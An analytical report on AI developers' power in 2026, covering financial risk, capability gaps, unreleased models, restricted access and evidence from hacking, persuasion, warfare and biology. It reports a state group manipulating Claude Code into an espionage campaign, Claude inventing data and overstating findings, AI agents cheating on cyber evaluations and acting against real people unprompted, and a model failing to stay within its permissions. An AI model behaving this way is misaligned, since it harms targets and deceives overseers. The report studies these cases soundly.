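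Anthropic is at greater risk from its spending commitments than from the $80.7 billion net loss it reported for the first half of 2026. It has committed to spending several hundred billion dollars on the assumption that sales will keep growing. Most of the net loss came from accounting charges, which grew because investors thought the company was worth more. The operating loss was $693 million, and Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale.

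Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, many American railways went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them into a few large systems. The tracks remained useful, but fewer people controlled them. Data centres and trained models could change hands in the same way, although chips lose value much faster than railway lines.

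It is less clear that today's leading developers would be the buyers. Anthropic has a great deal of cash but also enormous commitments, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft earn money from many other businesses. Those three might buy a failing developer's models and hire its staff, or take back the computing capacity it could no longer pay for. Customers would then have fewer suppliers, and market power could become significant AI power if one of the survivors had the only frontier model in an important field. A bust would therefore slow adoption while concentrating capability, which the adoption view does not account for well.

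### Uses that need almost no diffusion

Some uses of AI bypass most of the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, writes that Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview with reports that it had found thousands of flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Mundakkal (2026), in *Mythos, Measured*, a paper from the technology company Hexaware, only 12 launch partners and just over 40 other organisations had access. The model could find the flaws without hospitals retraining their staff or governments changing any laws.

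Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a software flaw has no effect until somebody exploits or repairs it. Repairs spread slowly because a software company has to test each one and millions of users have to install it. This delay gives attackers more time, so the slow organisational change that limits AI's effect on productivity also makes AI more effective as a weapon.

In May 2026, the two authors addressed such risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were answering a critic who agreed that AI's effect on the economy looked normal so far, but thought that dangers in cybersecurity and biology justified restricting what companies can release. They prefer to strengthen society's defences, and argue that governments have neglected doing so. Better defences would reduce the power of anyone who holds a model that poses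 these dangers, but they take time to build.

Adoption is therefore a good guide to the power that comes from doing an economy's everyday work, but a poor guide to the power a single organisation has when it can act on systems that everyone already uses. An AI that finds flaws in vulnerable software can confer this second kind of power without being widely adopted, because the software has already spread through the economy over decades.

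## How far developers are ahead of everyone else

Whether developers already have significant power depends heavily on how long others need to match their models.

### How researchers measure a lead

Researchers usually express a lead as a delay in months. They take a model from the group that is behind, find the first model from the leading group that scored at least as high on the same test, and subtract the release dates:

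delay = D − T

where D is the follower's release date and T is the leader's. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights, already scored 60. The delay tells us how long ago closed models had GLM-5.2's abilities, but not how long open-weight models will need to reach 60.

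*How far behind are open models?* gives another example, in which OpenAI's o1-preview crossed a threshold in September 2024 and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 crossed it 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months could describe the gap in September 2024 or the gap when R1 crossed the threshold, which matters if the gap is changing. Measuring the gap this way can also exaggerate the lead of closed models. The first model to pass a threshold often does so partly because of a lucky score, and closed models may get more chances at one because testers usually run more of them.

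### Rivals, open-weight models and China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is a competitor's judgement rather than a measurement, but test results for Claude Mythos Preview support it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that model by May 2026 in hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*.

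Researchers have studied the other gaps more systematically. Epoch AI compares open-weight with closed models, and Chinese with American ones, on its Capabilities Index, and lists newer results for particular skills in *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the open-weight gap on hacking tasks. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes its own estimate of China's gap.

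| Who is behind | Basis of the estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI, general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese models in late 2026 | ChinaTalk | 6–7 months |
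| Chinese models in late 2026 | Amodei's judgement | rarely more than 6–12 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different periods. Epoch's average for China goes back to 2023 and includes a 14-month gap, while its average for open-weight models covers only 2026. The open-weight models in these tests are mostly Chinese, so the two averages partly measure the same companies at different times. Amodei also gives the upper end of the usual range, which is compatible with an average of seven months.

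The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven on its cyber index. AISI found a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch's later cyber figure is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

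A delay in months can also look small when the difference in ability is large. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months and by 8 points on its index. The best closed models gain about 14 points a year, so 8 points would normally take almost seven months. The two measures may differ because the gap in points grows as soon as a better closed model comes out, while the delay is still measured from the older closed model that the best open-weight model has matched.

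Averages may also hide differences in the skills that matter most for power. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The test measured how far each model got in turning a flaw into a working attack, The Decoder reports. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 scored far lower and failed at the hardest levels, though it did better than GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

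Followers stay close partly because they learn from the leader. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. They can also read published research or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, so following roughly halves the delay.

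A country can also match another's models but get much less work out of them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which lets it run more experiments and more AI workers. This advantage is harder to copy than a method, and the delays in the table don't measure it.

These figures are politically sensitive. Anthropic campaigns for export controls to help democracies gain a "commanding lead" by 2028, so it has an interest in how people see the gap. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that Americans often describe China as catching up even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put its models behind. She blames this partly on a habit of mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements.

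### Models that only their developers can use

Almost all of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so the true gap may be much longer than any delay in the table. For example, if a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another four months to match it, people who rely on open-weight models are eight months behind the developer's staff.

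In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Her sources are more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that some people want the companies to stop training new models. According to Mills, the internal models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field.

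Mills gives no test results, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of normal progress or something much larger. Her sources are well placed to know, but people alarmed by a model may describe it by its most striking successes. The companies did not dispute the comparison in their replies. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow down releases.

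### The mathematical results

Outsiders can check the published results of unreleased models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI claimed in September it had used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. According to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those by reading them, so not all 722 can be counted as established results.

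The best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how large such errors can become, even for numbers too large to check by counting.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes his note, which says that he steered the work and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He published only Lean code, because his attempt at an ordinary paper had run to more than 250,000 pages. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude.

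Outsiders quickly confirmed that the code runs. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified it on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but number theorists have to read those definitions themselves to check that they express what Riemann meant. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make the argument much easier to study.

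We know less about how much of the proof came from Claude, because the only account is Alpöge's. An earlier result suggests that Claude could have contributed a great deal. Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi* reports that in August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased model to make a real attempt at the problem, and that the model worked alone for about a day and a half, splitting the work among 60 sub-agents and trying 650 ideas. It made partial progress, which Anthropic's mathematicians checked and then confirmed in Lean.

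The proofs are strong evidence that unreleased models can do important work, but weaker evidence that only one developer has them. OpenAI and Anthropic announced major results within about two months of each other, and Mowshowitz writes that Google has begun producing proofs too. A published theorem also gives its discoverer little power over others, because anyone can use it.

### The attack on newer encryption standards

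A discovery about encryption can give its holder more power than a theorem about primes, especially while the discovery is secret. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers in which an unreleased Claude model studied lattice cryptography, which hides data behind mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards from 2024, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattice cryptography to protect messages and digital signatures against future quantum computers.

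The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than any known method once the problems are large enough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, with the number of components held fixed, as

n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each component. The running times of the older attacks grow exponentially with n, so they become hopeless sooner. The notation leaves out constants, however, and these can be enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(16·log₂ n).

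| Size of each component (n) | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,024 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^512 steps | 2^1,600 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^2,304 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 steps | 2^3,136 steps |

In this example the new attack is faster only at sizes of about 5,000 or more. The real standards keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components, so they never reach such sizes. The review group estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

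The group consists of 21 independent cryptographers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Three independent researchers who had reviewed the paper also called the attack completely impractical in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), though one said it was surprising in theory. Anthropic gives money to NPR, but the group reached the same conclusion. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon but cannot yet tell whether the improvements will threaten the standards in use. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds a warning from security engineer Keegan Ryan that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist.

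Anthropic had shared its results with several of these cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before it published them, and the US government also received drafts. On the weekend before publication, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks and cryptocurrencies. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a draft, decided to reassure people himself. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to calm people. Hours before publication, two members of Congress requested a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and several government agencies.

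For two weeks, Anthropic decided who could know whether important encryption was safe. The attack turned out to be harmless, so knowing about it gave nobody access to anyone's systems. If it had worked against real keys, the people with drafts would have had two weeks to protect their own data or read other people's. Giving a few experts early notice is standard practice in security research and probably the safest choice, but it still lets the developer choose those experts.

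### Who may use a dangerous model first

Anthropic controlled both access to Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities and the news about them. Through Project Glasswing, just over 50 chosen organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June.

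A developer that gives some customers early access to a model decides who can repair their software first and who has to wait. Suppose partners get a model four months before other customers, and criminals can download an equally good open-weight model seven months after the partners started. The partners have seven months to find and repair their flaws, while everyone else has three. A small software company that needs five months for this work would finish in time only if it were a partner.

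The harm to outsiders is smaller when the partners make software that many others use. If the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even though none of them had access to the model. The hospitals' own custom programs remain exposed. Fifty well-chosen partners could still protect a large part of the world's computers, which is the best argument for restricting access. But the time for repairs may be short. In June 2026, a senior AISI official said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

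OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives selected organisations earlier or fuller access, but it withholds less from everyone else. OpenAI sells the public a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and says it will use Daybreak to widen access and relax those restrictions (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Ordinary customers can therefore use the model for law or programming and lack only its most dangerous skill, whereas Anthropic at first withheld its whole model from them. OpenAI's approach loses fewer sales, but it depends on the refusals working. Since July, both companies have reportedly needed the government's approval for their lists of partners (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

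A developer can also withhold a model from everyone outside the company. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. By late November, Mowshowitz was writing about the release of a version 6.2, so the public waited only weeks for a successor. OpenAI had good reasons to hold the model back, and the model was also less useful as a source of power because OpenAI had weak control over it. But customers had no say in the decision and no way to check the tests behind it.

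### Why a lead is hard to keep

Competition from rivals is the clearest limit on this power. Anthropic held Mythos back from February, and by May, before it lifted the restrictions, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on AISI's hacking tests. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer can therefore choose its partners for a few months, but it cannot stop a competitor from serving the organisations it has turned away.

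Withholding a model can also slow competitors. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies hold each model for six more months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two sides' best internal models might then stay the same or even widen. Withholding does less to slow another American developer that does its own frontier research.

Theft could end a developer's lead overnight, because someone who copied the weights of its best model would have that model even if their own research was a year behind. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original schedule, but Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry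 legal risk. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model on a large scale, so America's advantage in computing power would limit what China could do with one.

The remaining limit on withholding a model is money, because an unreleased model brings in no revenue to pay for the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Few companies could do this for long, and Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

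A developer could get around this limit by selling what a model produces instead of access to the model. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution to the safety problem, with the top companies keeping the most capable systems in-house and offering products for business, science and mathematics. A customer could buy a repaired program or a new drug design but could not ask the model for anything else. The developer would earn money from a model that no outsider could test, copy or learn from directly, so it would have much less reason to release the model.

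## What organisations can do with current systems

A lead of a few months gives a developer little power unless its best models can have large effects. Evidence of such effects comes from controlled tests of models and from what organisations have achieved with them. For hacking and persuasion, the clearest evidence comes from tests. For war, it comes from actual use, since armed forces already use AI heavily, though outsiders can't measure what it adds.

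### Cyber operations

The change since 2024 is clearest in hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at such tasks.

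Each of those tasks tests one skill, such as finding a weakness in a single program. A real attack links dozens of steps across many computers, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking this network takes 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

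Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

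Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45 per cent chance of completing the attack, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because the earlier version got stuck there and never finished.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders watching, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only if nobody notices the failures. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access, and that the tests can't show how it would do against strong defences.

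Another reason for caution is that some successes may reflect shortcuts rather than hacking skill. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But during AISI's testing, AI agents have also acted against real people and organisations without anyone telling them to, so their abilities are not confined to simulations.

Models have progressed quickly on AISI's measure, an 80% time horizon for hacking tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate for the newest models is uncertain because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the models complete nearly all of them. The test also understates what the models can do because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5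 million tokens. On the simulated networks, the models were still improving as they approached 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money can get more out of the same model.

Defenders can use these abilities too. Over two weeks in 2026, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The platform was a real system rather than a simulated one, but the team already had access to it and knew how it worked.

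Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known attack outside the laboratory. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic said the group had manipulated the company's programming agent, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 targets in several countries.

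Fortune (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the attack. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which Anthropic said no human team could match. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But the estimate doesn't measure how much of the work succeeded.

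Claude's errors would reduce the gain. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. If people still had to do 10 per cent of the original work, and checking took them as long again, the same staff could run five times as many operations rather than ten times as many.

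Outside experts disagreed about the rest. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and some suspected marketing. Critics in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* complained that the company had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders recognise the attack. One of them, the security expert Kevin Beaumont, thought the campaign should have had no operational impact because existing defences would probably detect the attackers' open-source tools.

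Without those traces, outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Anthropic has an interest in making its models look capable, though a company gains little by announcing that spies have used its product. The sceptics in TechRadar accept that AI makes attacks faster, so the dispute is mainly about how much of the work people still did. Even if the sceptics are right, by 2025 a state's hackers could hand much of the routine work of an intrusion to a product that anyone could buy.

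Their power was limited because they depended on a service that Anthropic could monitor and cut off. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not face that limit. Misuse of Claude has continued. An index of security reports lists 37 group labels under a September 2026 Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI*, though a label alone does not show how much harm a group did.

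### Persuasion

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and a system that faced professional debaters could not match them. To test whether this had changed, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, without saying which. The AI systems were frontier models from several companies, instructed to persuade by providing information. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people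 who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | Extra shift from AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

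Hackenburg and colleagues then had 43 of the debaters spend two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by one point, which could have been chance, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than AI.

AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when the researchers made it write at about their speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. AI seems to have won by giving people more claims in the same conversation.

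The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a persuader got facts wrong. An organisation that doesn't care about accuracy would therefore lose little persuasiveness by using an inaccurate model.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023 competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for these donations. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants gave real money, but giving up part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing a vote or setting up a monthly donation.

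Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI with an advantage of 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

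For a real campaign, the number of people it reaches may matter more than how well it persuades each of them. If 5 per cent of voters had one such conversation and responded as the participants did, average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.6 points at first and by only 0.1 points some months later. These are points on a scale of agreement with a policy, so they do not translate directly into votes. The effect could still matter if the conversations happened just before a close referendum, or if people had them often. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

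The 5 per cent may be optimistic, because the participants were paid to take part, whereas a voter can ignore a message from a stranger. Voters may also trust a friend more than either a debater or an AI. The experiments also do not show whether AI would win by voice or face to face, where it could not deliver almost 300 words instantly.

The clearest new ability AI gives a campaign is to hold a very large number of conversations at once. A million 14-minute conversations would take people about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 140 full-time canvassers. AI could hold them in a few days. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, but their own experiments did not measure effects on elections.

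Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all campaigns can buy the same models, developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer whose model argued well for one side of a referendum and refused to help the other could influence the result without running a campaign. The disadvantaged side could switch to a model of similar quality, if one existed and its developer was willing to help.

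### Military and intelligence work

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. In February, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. Anthropic and the Defense Department declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

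Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, so it may have done so again. No Americans died, while Cuba and Venezuela said they had lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel. These reports give no evidence that the raid would have failed or that more people would have died without Claude.

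The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. More than 1,000 of those strikes came in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through large amounts of data in seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described the most important of these tools, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. It also proposes which unit and weapon should strike a target, though people still have to approve each strike.

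Claude's exact role in Maven is less certain. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models until then. The Washington Post, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source said this turned weeks-long planning into real-time operations. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use, and says that Claude does not directly recommend targets.

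The two accounts may describe the same work, because an officer who asks Claude for a list of radar stations receives targets that other programs have found. But they give Claude different amounts of credit. A series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 supports Defense One's view. In those exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Palantir did not announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so this saving in labour did not depend on Claude.

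An unnamed official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from AI that recognises objects in images. If the gains multiply, targeting is now 50 times as fast. The number of strikes has not grown nearly as much. Cooper described the opening attack on Iran as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). An air force also needs enough aircraft, missiles and crews to strike the extra targets.

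Faster targeting also makes it harder to catch errors in old intelligence. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence had not updated its records. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Defense One argues that the military was choosing targets faster than it could check them.

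The evidence therefore supports a large gain in speed but not a different outcome. Defense One adds that the strikes were efficient but came without a clear explanation of how they would achieve the war's aims. In June, *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, called the peace deal with Iran "ignominious". AI could still have shortened the campaign or saved American lives, but the number of targets doesn't show whether it did.

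Since late 2024, officers have become able to question classified data in ordinary language and receive a new list of targets within minutes. Most of the resulting power belongs to the military as operator, because it commands the forces that carry out the strikes. Anthropic, as developer, had power because it was hard to replace. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The Pentagon made agreements with other suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

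### Biology

In biology, AI models' test results can differ greatly from the practical power they give users. Frontier models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory work, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this in a real laboratory.

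Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them how to do the experiments. Of the participants, 76 had only ordinary internet access, while the other 77 also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the usual safety filters switched off.

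The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. One more success among the people with AI would have made the two rates almost equal.

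The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues observed a much lower success rate without AI, which left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. People with AI also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than those without it. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

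Part of the difficulty was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner may not notice such an error. Written advice is also a poor way to learn what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

These results apply to beginners with models from mid-2025. A laboratory with trained staff could recognise bad advice and ask better questions, so it might gain much more from the same model. Later models may also make fewer mistakes. But the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The trial gives no evidence that an organisation without experts can now produce a dangerous virus that it couldn't have produced two years ago.

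### Where AI makes the most difference

The effects are largest where the work is digital, the user can check the results quickly and nobody else has to agree. Hacking an undefended network meets all three conditions, while the other domains meet only some.

| Domain | Physical work | Time needed to check a result | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Almost none | Often seconds | Nobody's, once the attacker has access |
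| Persuasion by text | None | Minutes for a stated opinion, months for a lasting change | The listener's |
| Military targeting | The strikes themselves | Hours or longer, and some errors appear only after the strike | Commanders and crews |
| Laboratory biology | Most of it | Often days | Suppliers of equipment and materials |

Current models are unreliable, but the same error rate limits a hacker much less than a biologist or an army, because a hacker can check the output quickly. Claude's output included false claims to have working passwords, but an attacker can try a password in a second and move on. A beginner who follows wrong advice about growing cells may lose several days before finding out, and an officer who trusts an outdated map may find out only after people have died.

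Physical work limits the whole project, just as the human steps limit software production. This is why faster targeting did not bring a similar rise in the number of strikes.

The persuasion experiments differ from a real campaign mostly because their participants had already agreed to a conversation, whereas a campaign must first persuade people to start one. Attackers can target a company's network without its consent.

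Even within a single domain, the power a model gives its user can depend on the target's defences. AISI's simulated company resembles a small hospital with old software and no one watching its network. AISI has not shown that a model could break into a better-defended target, such as a large bank with a security team. The same model could therefore give someone significant power over the hospital but none over the bank, until the hospital improves its defences or a better model gets past the bank's.

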